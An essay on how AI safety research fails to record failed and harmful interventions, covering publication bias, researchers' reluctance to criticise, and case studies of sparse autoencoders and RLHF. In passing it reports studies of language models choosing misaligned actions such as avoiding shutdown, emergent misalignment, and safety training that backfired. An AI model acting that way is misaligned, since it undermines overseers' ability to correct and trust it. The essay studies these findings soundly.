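# How AI safety can record and learn from its failed and harmful interventions

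## What counts as a failed or harmful intervention, and how a record becomes skewed

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, through accident or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An *intervention* here is anything someone undertakes to make AI safer, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running a research programme to build tools for inspecting what happens inside models, funding a research group, founding an organisation or lobbying for a law. Some interventions do not work, and some may have made matters worse. The field has recorded little about either. Medicine and the social sciences faced the same problem earlier, and researchers there have spent decades measuring how failures go missing from the record and trying out ways to prevent it.

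### Failed, harmful and null

A *failed intervention* is one that did not achieve its stated aim. One example is sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that a person can interpret. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether the method helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted directly to the model's internal activity, was almost perfect. Classifiers that used about twenty autoencoder features worked on familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data, to make the test fairer, closed only about half the gap, and the team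 cut back its basic research on the method.

The team used sparse autoencoders to find flaws in its own dataset, and did not conclude that the method is useless. Failure in this sense is always relative to an aim. Awkwardly, this means an intervention with no checkable aim cannot fail, and a fair number of grants and organisations probably have no such aim.

A *harmful intervention* leaves matters worse than they would have been without it. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes simulations in which groups of language-model agents received safety instructions. In Japanese, stronger instructions had the opposite of their intended effect. The experimenters then tried to correct this by telling some agents to address individuals instead of the group, but those agents became the largest source of the group behaviour that the paper classes as pathological. The setting is artificial, but the result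 fits the definition because adding a safeguard made the problem worse.

A *null result* is a study's finding that an expected effect did not appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on wrong answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Safety training might plausibly have made this better or worse. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and found about as much misbehaviour as in the ordinary version. This null result was not a failure, because it answered the study's question.

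Some disappointing results are more informative than others. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, distinguishes between studies with flawed methods, sound studies that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. The autoencoder result shows how hard it can be to tell. Smith and colleagues thought that the model might have no single internal concept of harmful intent, or that the concept was there and the autoencoder had missed it. Lee also warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, so a useful record has to describe the method in enough detail for readers to judge what kind of failure it was.

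### Harm needs a comparison that usually does not exist

An intervention fails if its outcome falls short of its aim, and it is harmful if its outcome is worse than what would have happened without it. Harm therefore has to be estimated, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers can sometimes build the missing comparison in a laboratory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether text about dangerous AI teaches models to behave dangerously. The question is uncomfortable for the field because safety researchers write a good deal of that text. The team trained language models from scratch on equal amounts of text, but filtered out most discussion of AI for one model. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the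 misaligned action 45% of the time, against 31% for the model trained on filtered text. On a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

Evidence of harm in this field is rarely much clearer than this, but it leaves a lot open. The filter removed science fiction along with safety papers, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap safety writing caused. The result can also depend on when researchers test the model. Another model, trained on extra documents about misaligned AI, did worse than the unfiltered model at first (51% against 45%), but better after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Each training run used roughly 20,000 hours of high-end chip time.

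Nobody can rerun history without a given company, grant or law to see what difference it made. In August 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021, argued in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers had sped up the technology they feared, partly through their work on training models with human feedback. The net effect of that work remains in dispute. The essay recounts a lot of history but makes little comparison with what might have happened otherwise. Ngo more or less concedes this, disclaiming both confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world and the ability to do reliably the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to judge it. Ngo makes the narrower charge that people brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

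Even that charge depends on a comparison with an alternative that nobody observed. One commenter on an earlier essay in the series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, asked what the balance between safety progress and capability progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that capabilities were easier to advance, in which case it is unclear whether any available route would have turned out better.

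People defending an intervention are equally free to imagine what would have happened without it. Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument, which holds that faster progress now uses up the easy gains and so makes later progress slower and less abrupt. Ngo considers the version about computing hardware unfalsifiable because its defenders can always construct an alternative history worse than the real one. This seems right, though a critic can just as easily construct a better one. Ngo adds that incentives influence which alternatives people choose, and that people inside AI companies tend to settle on those that make their own work look good.

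A more ordinary reason harm goes unnoticed is that people do not look for it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) disputes the assumption that safety training at worst has no effect, and argues that a model trained to resist attacks can end up less safe than the model it started from. Comparing the two is feasible, at least for training methods, because the developer already has the earlier model. For organisations and policies, a claim of harm is seldom stronger than the argument about what would have happened otherwise, so anyone recording such a claim ought to write down that alternative.

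### Where failures drop out

Even when the people who ran an intervention know that it failed, others may never find out.

The most common way for a project to fail may also be the least visible. A team gets poor results for some weeks, loses faith and moves on, leaving no finding to publish and often no sign that the project existed. The usual term for missing results is *publication bias*, which means that a study's result affects whether it is published. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* defines it as a systematic difference between the published findings and all the studies completed in an area, which excludes projects abandoned before completion.

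Other teams finish the work and never write it up. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list the deterrents for AI researchers: journals and conferences reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, few people cite them, and funders prefer positive results. In medicine, according to *The Use of (Network) Meta-Analysis in Clinical Oncology*, there is stronger evidence that results go unpublished because researchers lack the time or interest to write them up than because journals reject them. The DeepMind autoencoder findings nearly went unreported. The team did not think they suited a paper, but was willing to post them in a list of informal research notes.

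A failed experiment can also be reported as a success. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how easily this can happen when the subjects are language models. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a study testing whether models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in details such as the model family, the instructions and the treatment of outliers, and their results ranged from strong anchoring to none to the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and report a consistent effect across all three, which a reader would take for a robustness check. Recruitment costs limit this kind of searching with human participants, but another run with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, and the runs with unwanted results do not appear in the paper. This can happen without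 dishonesty, since a researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the experiment "works" may sincerely regard the earlier attempts as pilots.

Reviewers and editors may then reject an honest report of a failure. Their job is to reject weak studies, but they skew the record when they reject studies for reasons other than quality.

Some results never reach a reviewer because the researchers' employer doesn't release them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that AI companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety work that universities might once have done. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a safeguard that failed. It may also have a more respectable reason, since describing the failure could show attackers what weakness to exploit. This is an *information hazard*, a risk from spreading true information.

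Finally, colleagues may all know about a failure that is not written down anywhere a newcomer could read about it. Ngo describes an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people in the field, and admits to once downvoting a critical post because of a worry that it would alienate OpenAI.

Unlike the others, this last kind of silence is kept by people who did not run the failed project. A researcher who says nothing about their own failed project has the data and mostly lacks a reason to spend a month writing it up. Outlets that require less work would help, as would an obligation the researcher took on before knowing the result. Someone who stays quiet about another researcher's failure usually lacks the data, and could lose a job, a grant or a friendship by speaking up. Publishing venues can't fix that, even if they welcome null results. Such a person needs protection, and the person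 they criticise needs some assurance that the accusation will be checked.

### What readers see

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published paper is honest. Suppose that out of 100 attempts to make AI safer, 30 succeed and 70 fail, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but 20% of the failures.

| | Attempts | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 30 | 27 | 3 |
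| Failures | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 59 |

A reader of the literature finds 27 successes in 41 papers, an apparent success rate of 66%. The true rate is 30%.

In general, if a share *s* of attempts succeed, and researchers publish successes with probability *a* and failures with probability *b*, the apparent success rate is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). The distortion depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Here successes are 4.5 times as likely to be published, so the apparent odds of success are 4.5 times the true odds. Publishing more of both in the same proportion would not reduce the distortion. Doubling the publication rate for failures alone, to 40%, would lower the apparent success rate to 49%, still well above the true rate of 30%.

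The 20% figure is plausible. *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials* found that 64% of later-phase drug trials with confirmatory results were published, compared with 21% of those with invalidating or inconclusive results. However, the rates collected in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* vary widely.

If ten of the 56 hidden failures are instead published as successes, by the route Vaccaro describes, the reader sees 37 successes in 51 papers, or 73%. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) isolates this different kind of error with the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate. For psychology, Chauhan puts the gap at roughly 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56, as an order-of-magnitude estimate. With the ten disguised failures, it is 37/51 − 27/51, or about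 0.20. In the original example it is zero, since all 27 reported successes are real. So every success reported in a literature could replicate, and readers could still be badly wrong about how often attempts succeed. To correct that, they need to know how many attempts there were.

### What repetition costs

When failures are missing from the record, people also waste work by repeating them. Lee describes the familiar experience of learning, months or years into a project, that someone elsewhere had tried the same thing and quietly given up.

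Suppose teams try the same dead end one after another until one of them publishes the failure, and each publishes with probability *p*. The chance that the *k*th team is the first to publish is (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*, and the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*. At 20% that is five attempts, four of them avoidable, and at 50% it is two. The actual number can be much higher than the average. At 20%, there is about an 11% chance that ten teams in a row fail without publishing. If the intervention is harmful as well as useless, each attempt repeats the harm.

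The calculation assumes that teams work in turn, that each decides independently and with the same probability whether to publish, that another team is always willing to try, that later teams find the published report, and that one report is enough to stop them. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some teams hear about a failure through gossip and don't repeat it, which makes the estimate of five attempts too high. Differences in the odds of publication make it too low. If half of all dead ends have a 35% chance of publication at each attempt and the other half have a 5% chance, perhaps because everyone who works on them is bound by confidentiality, the average chance is still 20%, but the expected number of attempts rises to about eleven.

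The autoencoder work breaks two of the assumptions. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar negative result on a related task while the DeepMind project was going on, so neither team could have used the other's result to avoid the work. The duplication was also not clearly a waste. Smith and colleagues thought their own result was too weak to justify a change of direction by itself, and changed course because several other groups had also found negative results. A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cites the negative results as a reason for more basic tests of the method. If it takes three published failures to settle a question and only 20% of failures are published, the expected number of attempts is fifteen. Three of those provide the evidence needed to settle the question, and the other twelve are repeated work that happens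 because failures go unpublished.

### Devices for keeping failures in view

*Preregistration* means filing a dated plan of hypotheses, measures and analysis before the results are known. Readers can then check the paper against the plan and catch *outcome switching*, which means reporting different measures from those planned without saying so. This makes it harder to pass off a failure as a success. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI research venues do not require preregistration.

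A *trial registry* is a public database in which researchers enter clinical trials at the start and later post the results. Abandoned and unpublished trials still have entries, so readers can see how many trials were attempted, which they can't learn from the published literature alone. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. A *registered report* is a paper that a journal accepts based on its plan, before there are any results that could influence the decision.

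All of these depend on researchers disclosing their own work. Other fields use reporting systems that protect people who report a colleague's or employer's failure. The writer of an *anonymous report* is unknown to everyone else, including the people who receive it. The recipient of a *confidential report* knows who wrote it but keeps the name from everyone else. This allows follow-up questions but requires the writer to trust the recipient. Either kind may also need *de-identification*, the removal of details that would show which person or organisation the report concerns. That could be difficult in a field as small as AI safety, where colleagues may recognise the team from even a bare description of a project.

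## Interviews and testimony on why failures go uncriticised in AI safety

Most public evidence about why AI safety researchers keep quiet about each other's failures comes from the researchers themselves, in essays, forum threads and interviews. One of them helped write critiques of prominent organisations under a pseudonym. Some attribute the silence to fear, while others think people convince themselves that their work went well and so see no failures to report.

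### Silence that outsiders take for approval

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that researchers were afraid to criticise powerful people and were also charitable to colleagues, explaining weak arguments as honest mistakes and hardly ever as bad faith. As a result, he says, the field could not establish *common knowledge* of who was rationalising or lying, where everybody knows and knows that the others know too. People could have doubts for years without finding out how many colleagues shared them.

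The most useful example is Ngo's own. In 2022 or 2023, while Ngo worked at OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman used the overhang argument about computing hardware to defend faster progress on algorithms. Ngo remembers flinching away from the thought that Altman might not mean it. That changed only when Ngo heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which seemed to contradict the argument. Ngo's account of the flinch is better evidence than Ngo's inference that Altman was insincere, because it describes Ngo's own experience and does Ngo no credit. It also shows Ngo avoiding forming a criticism, which is different from having one and keeping quiet about it.

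A second example is Paul Christiano, whom Ngo considers the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI in its early years. Ngo looked for public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Yet Ngo understands that Christiano internally opposed the push to build larger language models to do safety research on them. If so, outsiders could not see the disagreement. Ngo adds that most alignment researchers at OpenAI, Ngo included, did no better.

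Employees in any industry tend to avoid criticising their employers in public. Ngo complains that outsiders did not know this was happening, and trusted the company partly because its safety researchers seemed content. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all safety projects are failing, and that insiders publicly criticise 60% of failing projects and 1% of sound ones. An outsider who hears no criticism of a project can then lower their estimate of the chance that it is failing from 50% to about 29%. If insiders criticise only 5% of failing projects, the outsider should lower it only to about 49%. An outsider who believes the rate is 60% when it is really 5% will therefore put the chance of failure at 29% instead of 49%, even if nobody has lied to them.

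Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and saw much of what this account describes at close range. But even the admission about downvoting a critical post is only partly certain. The vote is on record, though Ngo reconstructed the motive years later, after coming across the vote while rereading the post, and introduces it with "I think".

Ngo's charges against other people are weaker still. Ngo openly declines to treat anyone's stated motives as authoritative, which helps in spotting self-deception but also means that a denial from the accused counts for little. A signed public accusation can at least be corrected on matters of fact. After seeing further evidence, Ngo withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale.

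### Credit for holding back

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, replied to *What just happened?* that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to behave well when nobody notices, and wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, ACS members discussed how language models were limited by having no space to work through a problem, as people do on paper, and how software built around a model could make it better at acting on its own. They saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so they wrote nothing about them and went on with theory. Kulveit thought a group that had pursued the ideas might have grown and made its members richer and better known. ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money.

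Kulveit's other example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and went on to warn the public about AI. Ngo had held him up as a model of integrity. Kulveit pointed out that an even more scrupulous Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, so he would not have had an insider's fame to draw attention to his warnings, and no one would be citing him as an example.

This makes harmful interventions harder to record than Ngo's account suggests. From the outside, a researcher who drops a project because it would do harm looks the same as one whose project failed or one who never had a project. The ACS example has this problem, since the group left no public trace of the ideas it held back. To get round this, one commenter suggested posting a cryptographic hash of a dangerous idea and revealing the text once somebody else had published it. Another had considered doing this but gave up, because proving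 that you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and possibly experiments, for something you do not intend to pursue. A third thought it would be easier to deduct credit from people who did harm.

The hardship in the example was also shorter-lived than it first appeared. A commenter who estimated that ACS had received around $2 million and offered to donate was told that the difficulties were mostly in 2023–25 and that funding had since increased.

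The more important disagreement was about how poor incentives affect people. One commenter could probably have earned ten times as much by working to make AI more capable, but thought refusing was the obvious choice for anyone who expected that work to lead to human extinction. Kulveit doubted that most people can keep turning down money and status. In Kulveit's view, people's beliefs drift until the well-paid work looks harmless or even helpful, and cleverer people find more sophisticated justifications for it, so they seldom consciously decide to do harm for a salary.

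If Kulveit is right, fear explains only part of the silence. A frightened researcher knows that a project failed and might say so if promised anonymity, but one whose beliefs have drifted would sincerely say that it went well. Anonymity doesn't help in the second case. It would help more to have written down, before the work began, what result would count as failure. Ngo's flinch falls somewhere between the two cases, which suggests that people may not always know which case applies to them.

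The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI at tasks that people cannot easily check, disagreed with much of the essay but added that the effects of acting are easier to observe than the effects of not acting. People who look back on their own impact therefore tend to favour action, especially action that gave them more power to act. The same person gave three reasons for publishing less than before. Some of the work was dull, because it involved applying an obvious technique and fixing problems peculiar to the company's own systems. Some revealed proprietary details. Some made models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who cared more about winning the race or worried about helping competitors. None of these reasons involves fear of criticising anyone, and the first probably applies to many failures.

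### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

Much of AI safety developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and the two share funders, conferences and friendships. People in that movement have discussed its reluctance to criticise in more detail than AI safety researchers generally have. The reluctance depends a good deal on who has power over whom.

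An employee who criticises a manager usually gains little. The risk may be small, but it is hard to see because a resentful manager can keep quiet and act on the resentment much later. If each criticism carried an independent 3% chance of causing lasting resentment, someone who spoke up twenty times would have a 46% chance of causing it at least once. Employees who have seen the most failures have the most occasions to take this risk.

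Managers also rarely criticise their staff in public, but it is less clear that discomfort is the reason. A manager can reassign someone or decline to renew a contract instead of complaining publicly. That explanation works less well for middle managers, who cannot dismiss people at will. It also works less well when former employees criticise the organisation online, since a public reply would be an obvious step if it were not so awkward. Whatever the reason for their silence, managers often have the least reason to publish why a project failed, even though they know the most about it.

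Criticising funders is riskier, because there are few of them and their opinions tend to agree. An applicant who offends one may reasonably fear losing the support of the others, along with access to many of the senior jobs in the field. One person who had made grants, and who personally knew and respected many of the funders, was still nervous of them. Funders in turn seldom criticise organisations, and a published criticism of a small grantee would look like bullying. They decline to fund organisations instead, but others can learn little from a refusal, since it may reflect a weak project, a tight budget or a bad fit.

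Leaders also find it awkward to answer critics in public, because critics outnumber them and any reply looks like an attack on someone weaker. They can still act in private, so a critic who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the leader disagreed, was busy, or has decided never to work with the critic again. I expect this uncertainty to deter people from criticising even where no leader has ever retaliated.

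Among peers, the obstacle to criticism is friendship. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, started with no personal ties to the people who ran them, and it could argue about evidence from trials. Someone assessing an AI safety group will probably meet its staff at the next conference. They also have less evidence to argue about, so a judgement of the work easily becomes a judgement of the people and how well they think.

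Junior researchers may sometimes overestimate the danger of speaking up. A commenter on *What just happened?* thought that many newcomers to AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to misbehave, had partly wasted their time by copying senior researchers' projects without understanding the reasons for them. Small grants and short training programmes pushed them to start building within days. The commenter guessed that a mentor would have welcomed a request for six weeks to work out why the research mattered, but that the newcomers did not feel safe asking.

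Not everyone agrees with this account. A blogger who criticises effective altruism reported being invited often to speak at the movement's events, and found its members more tolerant of critics than many other communities the blogger belonged to, including some seriously intellectual ones, but also admitted to having been frightened at times. Another observer thought AI safety's real failing was indifference, and pointed to some careful posts questioning a central argument about deceptive AI that had drawn only one or two thoughtful replies. Being ignored deters critics less than being punished, but it still leaves them with little to show for their work.

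Leaders are badly placed to judge from their own experience whether people feel free to criticise. The people around them mostly share their views and feel safe enough to argue over details, so a leader can easily conclude that everyone speaks freely. Those with deeper disagreements may have stopped talking or left.

### What seventeen people called mistakes

People in AI safety do criticise the field when asked. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered when human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe and what might prevent one. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made, or was making, any big mistakes.

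Nine people said the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments, eight said it was too insular, and six criticised its communication with the public. Concern about safety had helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five people thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Four saw too little independent thought. Fewer objected to campaigns for a pause in AI development, or to the field's past neglect of government policy. Adam Gleave said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world."

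These people were speaking on the record, so the silence is not total. But criticising a movement is easier than criticising a colleague, since no particular person has to take offence. Few of the complaints identified an intervention, its aim and the evidence that it had failed. When the criticism was more specific, much of it was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential organisation known for mathematical theory. Nobody from MIRI took part, which McLean considers a serious gap. McLean had approached some of its staff, but none was available.

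One participant, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, defended MIRI's record. Hubinger argued that theory was the best option available when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Another, Ajeya Cotra, took MIRI's secrecy about its results as a bad sign, because secret research gets little outside feedback and a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. That inference is reasonable, but it also counts against the restraint for which Kulveit wanted credit, since a group hiding a dangerous success publishes no more than one hiding a failure.

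Participants were not asked about silence, so the interviews bear on it only indirectly. Three participants thought the field was too close to the leading companies, and the discussion touched on contracts that limit what staff can say about an employer, in some cases for life. Such contracts can silence even people who are not afraid of giving offence. Fear of criticism was not among the main themes, although Ngo was one of the 17 participants. Ngo complained at the time that AI safety sought too much power, and argued that it should earn legitimacy through openness.

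The counts can't reliably be turned into percentages of the field. McLean chose people for variety of opinion and background, seniority, and being easy to reach. All of them took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. The wording of the questions also changed as the interviews went on. A count of five means that at least five people held a view and thought it worth raising, but the other twelve may never have discussed it. Even if 17 randomly chosen people had all answered the same question, five agreeing would be compatible with anywhere from about 10% to 56% of the field agreeing.

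### Critics who hid their names

In 2023 a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community began anonymously publishing critiques of large organisations that had received little outside scrutiny. They had noticed that newcomers chose where to apply largely by an organisation's prominence and did not hear the frank assessments shared in private, so they tried to make such criticism public. They critiqued Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, and then Conjecture, a London start-up that had raised about $10 million from investors.

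The anonymous critics thought that signing their critiques would be professionally unwise. They also told readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. This was candid, but readers still could not judge what the bias might be. Anonymity also weakened the evidence because the critics often could not say when they had witnessed something themselves, since the detail might have identified them.

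The critique of Conjecture called the company's research poor, with unclear hypotheses and selectively chosen evidence. Anyone could check that claim against the published work. The critique also questioned the chief executive's trustworthiness, partly on the word of people who had asked for confidentiality. The authors acknowledged that Conjecture would struggle to answer such allegations without the details, which the authors could not share. They had sent the company a draft beforehand and published its response with the critique.

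Some readers of a critique of Conjecture defended its research as a set of long-shot bets, most of which would naturally fail. The critics replied that $10 million pays for about 33 years of one person's work at $300,000 a year, which is enough to try several approaches, and that good long shots yield useful information even when they fail. They would have welcomed rigorous negative results that saved others from the same dead ends, but complained that Conjecture's exploratory posts, with their vague hypotheses, did not provide any. Conjecture had published a retrospective admitting several mistakes, though the critics thought it overlooked the lack of rigour.

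Other readers disliked the personal material and doubted that a public forum could judge it. One who offered to help the authors had been considering a separate post about "substantial concerns" with Conjecture, which suggests that at least some of the unease predated the critique. Some readers also disagreed strongly with the substance of both critiques, including people who wanted more scrutiny of organisations after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

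The non-technical author found the reception painful. The Conjecture critique had taken many weekends to write, and answering comments took several more hours in the week it came out. Some commenters seemed to suspect deliberate deception, and the author wondered whether they would have written differently to people whose names they knew. After the second critique, the pair announced a short break. Their pseudonym had protected their careers, but it may have made the hostility worse.

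The main objection to their method came from someone who also used a throwaway account. This critic cited a "right to face one's accuser" and argued that unsigned attacks mixing fact, opinion and gossip invite abuse, because readers can't tell a rival acting in bad faith from an honest whistleblower. A reader replied that if people were afraid to criticise even a pseudonymous account under their own names, the original authors had good reason to hide theirs. The critic saw no inconsistency and offered to be verified. The proposed remedy was a small panel of trusted people from different organisations, who would learn the authors' identities and check their credentials, funding and possible biases.

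The panel would in effect turn an anonymous report into a confidential one. That would address the worry that anonymous critics are secretly rivals, as long as critics trusted the panel. This is a lot to ask when the panel may well include a critic's funder or former manager. The panel would do less for the accused. Even if it confirmed that a critic was an experienced researcher with no stake in a competitor, Conjecture would still face allegations about incidents that nobody would describe to it. Someone would also have to investigate the incidents.

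### How common the silence is

This testimony makes several motives believable but doesn't show how common they are. The people who speak are an unrepresentative group. Ngo had already left OpenAI with money and prestige, and acknowledged in the comments on *What just happened?* that this should make readers more sceptical of advice to sacrifice either. Researchers who are still afraid have an obvious reason not to write about it, and those who were never afraid have no particular reason to. The loudest critics tend to have the least to lose, and often the least inside knowledge. It is not known whether these biases, taken together, make the motives look more or less common than they are.

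Attempts to measure this reluctance directly have been limited. One writer ran some quick polls of their Twitter followers, but warned that the audience made the results very biased. A proper survey could ask members of each group how comfortable they feel criticising the others, which would at least show whether grantees are as nervous of funders as the anecdotes suggest. It would not show how often discomfort keeps people silent, since some speak up despite it and others say nothing because they are busy.

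A better survey would ask each respondent to describe the last project they saw fail first-hand, and to say whether anyone had published an account of it that a newcomer could find. If respondents named 200 different projects and 30 had such an account, the publication rate would be 15%. Asking about the last failure matters because people asked for any failure they remember will tend to pick famous ones, which are famous because somebody wrote about them.

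## Case reports of AI safety work that failed or did harm

Written accounts of failures are a poor guide to how common failure is, but they contain detail that a survey would miss. Doctors read similar documents, called *case reports*, which each describe one patient at length, to learn what can go wrong. In some of the five cases here, the people responsible published the failure themselves, while in others the public first heard of it from the victim or a newspaper.

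### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders without knowing how well the method worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to judge the method by its usefulness. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as ambitious as detecting deception, the autoencoders should already make some new task possible, or at least come close to the best simple method.

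The team tested autoencoders on detecting harmful intent partly because it expected them to do well. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained classifiers on the internal activity of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as it processed 4,046 prompts. They kept 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds for the test. Some of these were harmful requests disguised in new ways, and others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

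The score was the chance that a classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder classifiers were weak on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

A further test suggested a possible reason. An autoencoder can rebuild an approximation of the model's activity from its features, and the team fitted a linear probe to this approximation. The probe's score fell by about 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the team adapted the autoencoders to chat. The autoencoders had therefore lost some information that mattered for the task. Smith and colleagues guessed that this was one of several causes.

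The autoencoders may also have improved the results of the linear probe they were compared with. While inspecting the autoencoders' features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to do so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed such clues from the data. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team disclosed this, but thought that simpler methods could probably have found the same flaws.

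In February 2025, a month before DeepMind's team published, Kantamneni et al. noted that there were few negative results about the practical uses of autoencoders. The favourable studies they cited each examined one example in detail, against alternatives of uneven quality. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, from the same group, helps to explain the shortage. Autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to succeed, tried hard to find a strong alternative. A team that stopped before that step could have published a success, so other researchers should probably put as much effort into the rival method as into the one they favour.

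No list of true concepts exists to check sparse autoencoders against, so in 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data whose features the researchers already knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Even a disclosure as full as DeepMind's left out some of what the team knew. The team changed direction partly because of the experiment, but also because other attempts had failed, such as using autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model, and because flaws kept turning up in the method. One member later found it awkward to explain this overall judgement alongside the experiment, and admitted leaving thoughts about promising uses in internal messages and document comments. A reader who saw only the experiment could reasonably have thought the decision hasty.

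By December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to working directly on safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is what sparse autoencoders are for, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrated on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

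Lindsey's update is weaker evidence against autoencoders than DeepMind's, because several of Lindsey's reasons concern new demands on the team. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them, and recent incidents have created a need for people who can investigate why a model misbehaved. A team might drop even a productive line of research for reasons like these. Lindsey's update can help someone decide what to work on, but DeepMind's is more useful for judging whether autoencoders work, because it includes a prediction, a rival method and scores.

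### Training on human feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Several of its pioneers hoped it would be a step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Paul Christiano, for example, proposed combining many systems that imitate humans into one that was more capable but still safe.

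*What just happened?* contains the fullest case that this work backfired. Ngo argues that the engineering diverged from the theory almost at once. The engineering began with simple behaviours in toy environments, moved to language models, and culminated in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done very little of this work differently.

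Safety also became a reason for building larger models. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei said in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully with people. Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 high-end chips. Later, John Schulman's team at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and used techniques from InstructGPT. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

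About two months after the launch, Christiano (2023) published a defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He stood by the original reasons for working on the method between 2017 and 2020, but did not claim that all such work was good, and warned against vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. Christiano argued that the method made little commercial difference, because developers could get nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers and could fix the obvious problems with cruder techniques. He also made a version of the overhang argument, that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly.

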